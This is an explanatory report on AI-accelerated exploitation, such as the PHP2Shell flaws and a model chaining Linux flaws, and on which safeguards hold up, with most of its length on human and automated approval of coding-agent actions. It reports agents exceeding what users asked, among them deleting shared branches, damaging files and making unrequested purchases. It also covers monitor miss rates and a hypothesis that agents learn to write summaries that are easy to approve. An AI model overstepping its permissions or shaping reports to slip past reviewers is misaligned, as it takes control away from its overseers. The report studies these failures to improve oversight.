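Attempts then multiplied within minutes. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by early the next day. A researcher at the security startup Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day.

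Very few attempts seem to have worked. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said that while preparing for the release, "we were expecting a much faster track of the attackers". As of 26 October there had been no mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on his decoy servers, but he had deliberately set them up to make the attack easier. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but later withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm the link.

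GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives the most precise timings. The company, which runs sensors across the internet, had counted 209,276 exploitation attempts by the evening of 28 October. Only two had succeeded against its vulnerable sensors, both from the same address. The first success came six days and 15 hours after the flaws were officially published. The time to exploit for PHP2Shell was minus four days based on the first attempt Amazon recorded, but nearly a week based on GreyNoise's first success, so an average that mixes the two methods would be meaningless.

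Reports of real break-ins also appeared on 28 October. Arghire (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*, describes attackers who combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit to take full control of firewalls, the devices meant to protect a network. They also broke into two servers of an organisation affiliated with the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls, while The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports 25 servers and calls the exploit AI-assisted. By either count, this was a serious intrusion by a capable group, but it affected far fewer machines than Slammer.

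Observers still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, admits expecting a wave of mass hacking, and says it didn't come mainly because the flaws were hard to exploit and because the largest hosting companies had received the fixes before the public release, under a secrecy agreement that mostly held.

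The difficulty of the flaws counts against the strongest claims about AI, because many people with good tools and strong incentives were trying, and most apparently had nothing that worked reliably after five days. But because fixes came early, the fastest attackers never faced an unprepared web. Some possible targets, including Japanese banks and airlines, had also taken services offline. The lack of reported break-ins after one week is also weak evidence, because the breaches in Farhang and Grossklags' data took an average of 198 days to discover.

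It seems attackers can now try a new flaw against much of the internet within an hour, but most of them may still need days or weeks to exploit a difficult one reliably. That extra time is useful, but a company that needs two weeks to approve a patch shouldn't count on it.

### Do defenders gain the same speed?

Defenders can use the same AI models and often get them first. The PHP developers had scanned their code with a Mythos model earlier in the year, and Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally. Defenders also benefit from each discovery for longer, because the exploit loses its value as people install a fix that keeps working.

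This reply is good for finding flaws but weaker for the work that follows, because people still do much of it. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles PHP's security reports, and that no report gets a verdict until one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. Between July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and also handled over 100 reports that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation says AI helps to check and group the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

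Even if developers write fixes faster, companies still need time to install them. If a company needs 14 days to test and install a patch, and attackers have an exploit one day after the patch is released, the company is exposed for 13 days. It would still have been exposed for 13 days if AI had let the PHP developers write their fix in one day instead of 71, because attackers can start studying a patch only when it comes out. To shorten that period, the company has to test and install patches faster.

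More discoveries also mean more patches to install. As with any review queue, a backlog builds up once patches arrive faster than a company's staff can test them, even if every patch is an improvement. Staff can skip some of the testing, but a bad patch can break systems the company depends on.

Patches written in a hurry may also need replacing. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete October fix. Administrators who had updated promptly in October had to update again four weeks later. Others may not have updated at all, since many servers were already running outdated versions of PHP when the emergency began, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

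So some defenders gain more than others. A large hosting company can protect many websites with one update, and in October the largest ones could install it before attackers had a patch to study. A small business running its own server had to wait for the public release, and by then Cloudflare was already seeing thousands of attempted attacks.

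## Which safeguards kept working, and why?

The safeguards that kept working don't depend on the attacker being slow. Some are hard barriers, which hold no matter how often a program tries them. Some are automatic responses that act as fast as the threat. Others are imposed delays that last as long for a program as for a person.

### Hard barriers

TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, which the security consultancy published in August 2026, argues that AI doesn't let attackers bypass safeguards the way the "noclip" cheat lets video-game players walk through walls. AI reduces the time and money lost on each failed attempt, so a program can keep trying variations long after a human attacker would have run out of either. But repeating a rejected login doesn't make the system accept it, and a computer with no network route to a database doesn't gain one through more attempts.

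TrustedSec bases this claim on reasoning and professional experience, not measurements, and its main example is an attack that worked. Over a weekend, a researcher used four AI agents to find a way to take over websites running WordPress, which has about half a billion installations. Anyone on the internet could reach the flawed part of the software, and exploiting it required no password or unusual settings. Few flaws are so easy to exploit, and many are useful only to someone who already has a login or access to the network, neither of which a better AI model provides by itself.

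*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Anthropic's security researchers used the model to search for flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most web servers. The model found many, including some that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it hadn't turned any of those into a working remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. But when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

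Carlini and colleagues distinguish friction from hard barriers in the same way as Anthropic's advice to security teams, but they also report that the model got around one of their examples of a hard barrier. That barrier places the core of the operating system at a random location in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to write. It stopped the model from guessing the location but didn't protect against a leak elsewhere, so the model first found another flaw that revealed the location.

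A hard barrier can therefore still have flaws. The model also found ways to log in to some web applications without a password, and errors in widely used cryptography software, though it didn't break the underlying mathematics. A random 128-bit key is as hard to guess as ever, but a program that checks the key incorrectly may let in someone without it. TrustedSec makes a similar point about companies, most of which have accumulated years of exceptions, old systems and half-finished installations. AI makes it easier to search all of these for a gap.

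TrustedSec lists rate limits among the controls that still work, while Anthropic lists them among those that weaken. Both can be right, because a limit holds if the attacker can't get more identities, as with the passcode limits that an iPhone enforces in hardware, and weakens if new identities are easy to get.

**Phishing-resistant login.** In *phishing*, an attacker tricks someone into entering their login details on a fake website. Many services ask for a short code as well as a password, and the code often expires after 30 seconds. The time limit stops a thief who tries the code later, but a program can use it as soon as the victim types it. *Slopportunity knocks* (2026), by the security consultancy Latacora, warns that current phishing sites easily collect codes from apps, text messages and emails. It describes only passkeys and hardware security keys as resistant to phishing.

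A *passkey* replaces the code with a pair of mathematically linked keys, which the user's device creates for one website. The website stores the public key, and the user keeps the private one. At each login, the website sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The browser uses the passkey only at the web address it belongs to, so a perfect copy of the site at another address gets no usable signature, even if the user is fooled.

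TrustedSec expects staff training to become less effective as AI improves the writing in phishing emails, while a passkey works the same however persuasive the email is. The weak point is often account recovery. If someone who loses their phone can get back into the account with an emailed code, an attacker can try to steal that code instead.

**Least privilege** means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Suppose 1% of a company's internal systems have a flaw that an intruder could find and use. An intruder with a stolen account who tests ten systems by hand before giving up has about a 10% chance of finding a flaw. A program that tests all 200 systems the account can reach has an 87% chance. If the account can reach only five systems, the chance falls to 5%, however long the program runs.

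Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) recommends setting an agent's permissions separately for each task, but warns that access controls won't prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. For example, an agent that needs permission to delete old files can delete the wrong ones. Least privilege usefully limits the damage to the files the agent can delete, but somebody has to work out in advance what each task needs. If they allow too little, people can't do their jobs and start asking for exceptions.

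### Automatic responses

Email remains usable, even though a program can send millions of messages for very little money, largely because other programs examine the messages before anyone reads them. A spam filter typically scores each one on the sender's past behaviour, whether the message really comes from the address it gives, its wording and links, and how people treated similar messages. The filter then delivers the message, moves it to a spam folder or refuses it.

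A large organisation that receives a million messages a day would need 174 people working eight-hour days to check them by hand, at five seconds each. With a filter, it could handle twice the volume by adding computing power instead of hiring another 174 people.

Filters also make mistakes. If half of those messages are spam, and the filter misses 1% of the spam and catches 0.1% of the legitimate mail, it delivers 5,000 spam messages a day and sends 500 legitimate ones to the spam folder. People mostly put up with this because they can check that folder. A filter can act instantly and without human approval partly because its mistakes are easy to undo.

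AI-written messages will probably make filtering harder. A filter can use one message to recognise thousands of copies, but TrustedSec notes that models can vary the wording to avoid such matching. The sender's past behaviour should remain a useful signal, since it doesn't depend on the text. A message that gets through must still persuade its reader, and an attacker who obtains a password this way must still get past the login and access controls.

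#### The five-second pause

Financial markets use *circuit breakers*, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far or too fast. One halted trading on 6 May 2010, during what became known as the flash crash. Much of the selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official investigation, reports that the E-Mini fell 5% within four and a half minutes.

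At 2:45:28 that afternoon, the exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). The contract had just reached its lowest price of the day. When trading resumed, the selling pressure eased, more buyers came in, and prices stabilised.

The pause is meant to interrupt a cascade of *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to set off the next. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* explains that a pause lets new orders arrive to match the ones waiting to sell. Trading programs and people already watching the market can place orders within five seconds, though that is far too short for anyone to find out why the market is falling.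 Nobody at the exchange had to notice the fall or decide to stop it.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause led to the rally that followed. The timing supports this, although CME has an interest in saying so and nobody can know what would have happened without it. The recovery was incomplete. According to FIA, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. The pause applied only to futures, and some individual shares briefly traded for as little as a penny that afternoon.

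FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. This seems right, because a brief interruption may be enough to stop a cascade of automatic orders, but people need time to read the news and decide what it means.

#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because no automatic control stopped its faulty orders. According to the US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had failed to copy new software onto one of eight servers. An obsolete function on that server kept sending orders to the market for 212 customer orders that Knight had already filled. Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 every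 second.

When the market opened, senior employees at Knight noticed a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit within the first second.

Knight relied on people to watch its main risk-monitoring screen, which didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The firm also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so employees tried to find the fault while the orders continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the obsolete function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

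Knight's staff had also missed an earlier chance to catch the error. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, and the market didn't open until 9:30. Knight hadn't set these emails up as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. The hour and a half before the market opened would have been enough time for a person to respond if someone had been checking the emails.

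The two cases aren't a controlled comparison, since in one an exchange paused a single contract and in the other a firm lost control of its own orders. Still, a stop connected to the $2 million limit would almost certainly have reduced Knight's loss enormously. The SEC notes that the firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Automatic stops also produce false alarms. A US stock market is normally open for six and a half hours, or 23,400 seconds. A check that runs every second and is wrong once in 10,000 times would halt trading more than twice a day. A looser threshold would cause fewer false alarms but allow larger losses before the stop halted trading. A short pause like CME's makes this choice easier, because a mistaken halt lasts only a few seconds.

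### Imposed delays

In Schwartau's formula, P > D + R, protection (P) has to last longer than detection (D) and reaction (R) combined. In many of the failed safeguards, P depended on how fast attackers worked, so it shrank when they automated. An imposed delay sets a minimum for P, so defenders know they have at least that long to detect and react.

| Delay | Length | Who can use the time | What they can do |
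|---|---|---|---|
| Changing critical settings on an iPhone | One hour | The phone's owner | Mark the phone as lost and secure the account |
| Holding a suspicious UK payment | Up to four business days | The bank, its customer and the police | Find out whether the payment is a scam |
| Installing a new software release | Set by the user, often several days | Security researchers and the release's distributor | Find and withdraw a malicious release |

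**Stolen phones.** Thieves used to watch people type their passcodes and then steal their iPhones. With the passcode, they could empty bank accounts, read saved passwords and turn off the service that locates a lost phone, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026). Apple responded in 2023 with an optional feature called Stolen Device Protection and made it the default in 2026.

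When an iPhone with Stolen Device Protection on is away from familiar places, anyone changing the Apple Account password must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and then pass another scan. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* says the delay gives the owner time to mark the device as lost. The delay also helps if a thief forces the owner to unlock the phone, because the thief would need the owner again an hour later. It is only part of the protection, since some actions, such as using saved passwords, require one scan and no wait.

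In *authorised push payment fraud*, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. A passkey doesn't help, because the real customer is logging in. Most UK transfers arrive within seconds, which leaves the customer little time to reconsider.

Banks previously had to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious payment for a further 72 hours (Lessar and Baxter, 2024). The bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day. It must also need more time for enquiries, and can't hold the payment for longer than necessary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

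The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how UK banks should use the time. They can contact the customer, the police or others who may know more. They can also try to talk the customer out of paying, which matters when a victim trusts the criminal and might go to another bank if the first one refused.

**New software releases.** Programmers build on packages of shared code, which a *package manager* downloads and updates for them. If an attacker takes over the account of someone who maintains a popular package and publishes a malicious version, automatic updates can spread it to many companies before anyone has looked at it. Some package managers, including pnpm for JavaScript, therefore let users set a minimum age for new releases. With a minimum of seven days, the package manager installs only versions that are at least a week old. If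 researchers find the malicious code on the second day and the distributor withdraws it, users with this setting never receive it.

### What the waiting costs

Honest users also have to wait. The University System of New Hampshire's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns people that its walk-up help desk can't properly troubleshoot an iPhone during the security delay. Apple reduces the burden by dropping the delay at home, at work and other places the owner regularly uses the phone. But a thief who takes the phone at the owner's workplace also avoids the delay there, unless the owner has chosen to apply it everywhere.

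False alarms are a bigger problem for banks. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 80% of fraudulent payments and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million payments, it would flag 800 fraudulent and 9,990 legitimate ones, so 93% of the delayed payments would be legitimate. Investigating every flagged payment for 20 minutes would take about 3,600 hours. Delays can therefore easily create a review queue, with all the problems of such queues. The FCA tries to limit false alarms by telling banks that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. A bank must also refund customers for interest and charges caused directly by the delay, but not for wider losses such as a missed investment.

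These drawbacks create pressure to shorten delays or make exceptions. During the FCA's consultation, some respondents asked it to exempt payments that customers start through another company's app. The FCA replied that its guidance couldn't exempt any type of payment from the law.

Some of the pressure to install software updates quickly comes from security advice. Carlini and colleagues recommend treating updates that fix security flaws as urgent. Anthropic advises companies to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and says of manual approval steps that "delay is now the primary risk". A company that waits seven days before installing any release would miss that target by six days.

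The advice to wait and the advice to hurry address different dangers, since a new release may contain an attack or a fix for a security flaw. A company can delay ordinary updates and install security fixes without the delay. It shouldn't rely on the release's own description to tell them apart, because an attacker who controls a package can label a malicious version as an urgent fix. A separate security advisory is safer evidence, but somebody has to check it promptly.

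A delay also achieves little if nobody checks anything during it, which is partly why Facebook rejected a delay for live video. If all users of a package wait seven days and rely on one another to find problems, a malicious release still reaches them, only a week later. The wait helps only because some researchers and automated scanners examine new releases immediately.

Banks can run into the same problem even when they try to investigate. Some respondents asked the FCA what a bank should do if time runs out and it is still suspicious but has learned nothing new. The FCA answered that delaying a payment doesn't change when a bank can refuse it. If the bank had no grounds for refusal at the start and couldn't reach anyone who knew more, it may have to send the money after a four-day delay.

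## Can a person approve each action of an AI agent?

A person can approve each action of an AI agent if the agent proposes only a few. Coding agents can propose hundreds in a session, and their users approve nearly all of them. In the largest test so far, most people also approved a clearly dangerous command.

### How approval prompts work

An *approval prompt* is a request for a person's permission before an agent carries out its next action. Say an agent is tidying up a software project and proposes to delete a folder. The program that runs the agent shows the command to the user and waits. If the user allows it, the program deletes the folder and the agent continues. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or give up.

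Because the agent pauses for approval, protection in Schwartau's formula lasts as long as the person takes to decide. Nobody has to react within seconds, the way the defenders against Slammer had to. But the pause also creates a queue of actions waiting for review.

Suppose an agent proposes an action every five seconds, or 720 an hour. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each can handle 120 an hour, so one agent needs six reviewers and 100 agents need 600. To keep up with one agent, a single reviewer would have to decide every five seconds for as long as the agent ran.

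These figures apply only if the agent can work on something else while a request waits. If each step depends on the one before, extra reviewers don't help. Every action then takes 35 seconds instead of five, and an hour's work takes seven hours. Unlike Clarkesworld's queue, this one can't grow without limit, because the agent proposes nothing new while it waits. But the agent is slow, and the user can speed it up at any time by approving requests without reading them.

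Many agents take far fewer actions than this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Reviewing ten steps at 30 seconds each takes five minutes. Approving every action is difficult mainly for agents that do long tasks, and most of the evidence comes from coding agents.

### What people do with the prompts

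Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless and a careful reviewer might also approve 97% of it. Finding out whether people are checking requires showing them a request they should refuse.

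Anthropic gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one of the approval prompts. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers would have added very little to the automated check. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

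Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains much of the drop, but not why most testers approved the command when they had just started.

Anthropic, which sells the product that includes the automated check, published these results to support making the check the default. The testers also risked little, because the code wasn't theirs. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, three of whom said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. People may therefore do better on real projects, but they would have to improve greatly to match the automated check.

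People did much better in an experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one group, 34 participants decided on each action separately. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and took about eight seconds per decision.

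The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the number and wording of prompts matter a good deal. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action and had no other work to do, but 12 of the 34 still let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Approval prompts for coding agents are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, someone who approves a command that runs a script approves whatever the script contains. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. Reports of damage leave out the cases in which a prompt worked, so they can't be used to estimate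 how often approval fails.

Anthropic says that 62% of users have either turned the approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that can do the most damage, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. An earlier Anthropic study, described by The Decoder, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and step in when something goes wrong. They then have to react quickly, because the agent no longer waits for their approval.

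Developers' own accounts are somewhat more flattering. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeated the point of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

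### Fatigue and lost skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026), argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). In the short run, people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is known as *approval fatigue*. In the long run, people who leave the work to an agent lose the skill they need to judge it, and beginners may never acquire that skill.

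Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the routine work that keeps an operator in practice, but still relies on the operator to step in when something unusual happens. Similarly, a developer who hasn't written a database command for a year may have to judge whether an AI agent's command will erase customer records.

Mitchell and colleagues add that users' fatigue could also worsen the agents' behavior. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success. The agents could then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make users even less likely to look closely.

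Mitchell and colleagues argue against assuming that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs permission to act, often as part of a long plan that is hard to keep in mind. So far, users seem to approve more as they gain experience with Claude Code, without checking better. That could be a reasonable adaptation if the agents have become more reliable, but approval rates alone can't show whether it is.

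The problem grows with the number of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls it *oversight saturation*. Agents produce more activity than their overseers can examine, and the overseers respond by trusting the output, approving by reflex and eventually disengaging. The report warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

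These claims rest on very different kinds of evidence:

- **Missed dangers and declining attention** have been measured directly, most clearly in Anthropic's experiment.
- **Lost skill** is less certain for agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other uses of automation and AI, including essay writing, and on what developers say about themselves.
- **The training feedback loop** is a hypothesis.
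- **Oversight saturation** is part of an analytical framework that draws on earlier research, with no new measurements of reviewers.

Fatigue could cause a reviewer who checks more actions to let more dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The test set had 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult. When the reviewer received all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, but the share fell to 42% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. Anthropic's testers also got worse as they went on, but their reliability started at 17% rather than 100%, so showing them fewer prompts would have helped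 much less.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and guard against trusting it too much. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output. None of this requires a person to approve every action.

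Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

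*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act doesn't define "agent", so an agent's duties depend on what it is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a coding agent usually isn't. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover most of the approval prompts that researchers have studied.

For high-risk agents, Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring oversight in proportion to the system's autonomy. They argue that any technical standard based on the article must address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps by itself. When they wrote in April, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The earlier legal scholars they review conclude that the Act assumes products with stable risks and clearly assigned roles, and that agents fit these assumptions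 poorly.

Spain's data protection authority offers a more practical rule in its guidance on privacy law. Under this "rule of 2", an agent without human oversight shouldn't do all three of the following: handle input from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. A recruitment agent that reads applications from strangers, stores their personal details and sends rejections does all three. To follow the rule, a company could have the agent draft the rejections and a person send them.

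This rule specifies where a person is needed but not how much work that person can do. Mitchell and colleagues make the same criticism of governance frameworks generally, which list overseers' duties but barely address whether people can realistically perform them. A recruiter who spends five seconds on each of 500 draft rejections keeps a human in the process but hardly provides the effective oversight that Article 14 calls for.

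### Sending less to the reviewer

The obvious remedy is to ask people to approve fewer actions. The table shows how many reviewers 100 agents would need if each agent still took 720 actions an hour. The 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic's tests, and the other inputs are illustrative.

| What a person reviews | Requests per hour | Time for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 72,000 | 30 seconds | 600 |
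| Only irreversible actions, if 1 in 100 is irreversible | 720 | 30 seconds | 6 |
| Plans that each cover 60 actions | 1,200 | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Harmless actions that an automated check wrongly blocks (0.4%) | 288 | 30 seconds | 3 |

**Irreversible actions.** *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which software always blocks some actions, always allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The design sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much harm they could do. This fits how people already behave, since 76.6% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

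Sorting the actions is hard. Deleting a file can be undone if there is a backup, but emailing a confidential file to an outsider can't, even though the original is intact. Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. For example, an agent might have permission to read a salary file and to post updates to the whole company, but not to post the salaries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines this problem and tests an approval screen that connects each request to the relevant earlier steps.

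Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants chose a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, never allow, or ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall they blocked about 40% of excessive actions, roughly 20 percentage points fewer than the group that decided on each action separately. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered, because they left participants nothing to decide at the time.

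Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they also give reviewers less practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some of the work for people. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they also recommend planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers notice. An organisation that did this would at least know whether its reviewers catch 14% of dangerous actions or 90%. Reid and colleagues would also set a maximum load for each reviewer and slow down or pause agents when requests exceed it. The agents would then get less done, which may be why companies would rather let reviewers hurry.

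People seem to take an AI agent's plans more seriously than its single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that users read the plans. A plan also shows what the steps are for, which is hard to tell from one command.

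An agent may not follow the plan a person approved, or may interpret it too broadly. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code. The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A user could easily approve a plan worded that way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan is much safer if the system then limits the agent's permissions to what the plan needs.

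Checking only the finished work is a poor substitute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident in the result but missed hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A check at the end also can't recover a file that the agent has already sent to the wrong person.

### Automated approval

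Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most approval prompts for new sessions on several of Claude Code's paid plans. According to Anthropic, the software allows edits inside the project's folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. A second AI model checks the rest, first making a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then looking more carefully at anything it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

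When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. The check resembles a spam filter, but its mistakes can be much harder to undo, because a dangerous command that gets through may do permanent damage.

In March, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, cutting its miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

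The evidence from actual use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

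Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that automated approval is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment still got through. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, 100 agents working at the pace in the table would attempt about seven dangerous actions an hour. The automated check would miss nearly one of them, while people who performed like Anthropic's testers would miss about six. A company that can't accept one missed dangerous action an hour needs hard barriers as well as automated approval.

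An AI model used to check an agent may make the same mistakes as the agent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models for the work and the checking.

Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. People are more likely to review carefully if they do it rarely, but they can still decide badly when the right actions are sent to them. Yan also tested an automated reviewer that sent people all seven excessive actions and only three of the 11 necessary ones. The participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the group that had reviewed everything. The sessions were too short for fatigue to matter much, and the prompts described each action without recommending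 an answer. Explaining why the automated reviewer had stopped the action might help, though people could start deferring to the explanation.

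## Can a person stop an AI agent in time?

A person can stop an AI agent in time if the harm builds slowly, somebody is watching, and the stop control works. In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, at least one of these conditions was missing. Some agents did damage within seconds, while others broke into real organisations' systems and nobody noticed for months.

A person can watch an agent and interrupt it instead of approving each action, as many experienced users of Claude Code do. The person follows a running log or receives alerts and presses stop when something looks wrong, but the agent keeps acting until then.

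### Where the time goes

Schwartau's formula divides a response into detecting and reacting. For an AI agent, four stages are more useful because each has a different remedy. The times below are illustrative, for an agent that acts every five seconds and a person already at a desk.

| Stage | What has to happen | Time | Actions the agent takes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An alert appears and somebody looks at it | 60 seconds | 12 |
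| Understanding | That person works out what the agent is doing | 2 minutes | 24 |
| Deciding | They choose to stop it, or find someone with the authority to | 30 seconds | 6 |
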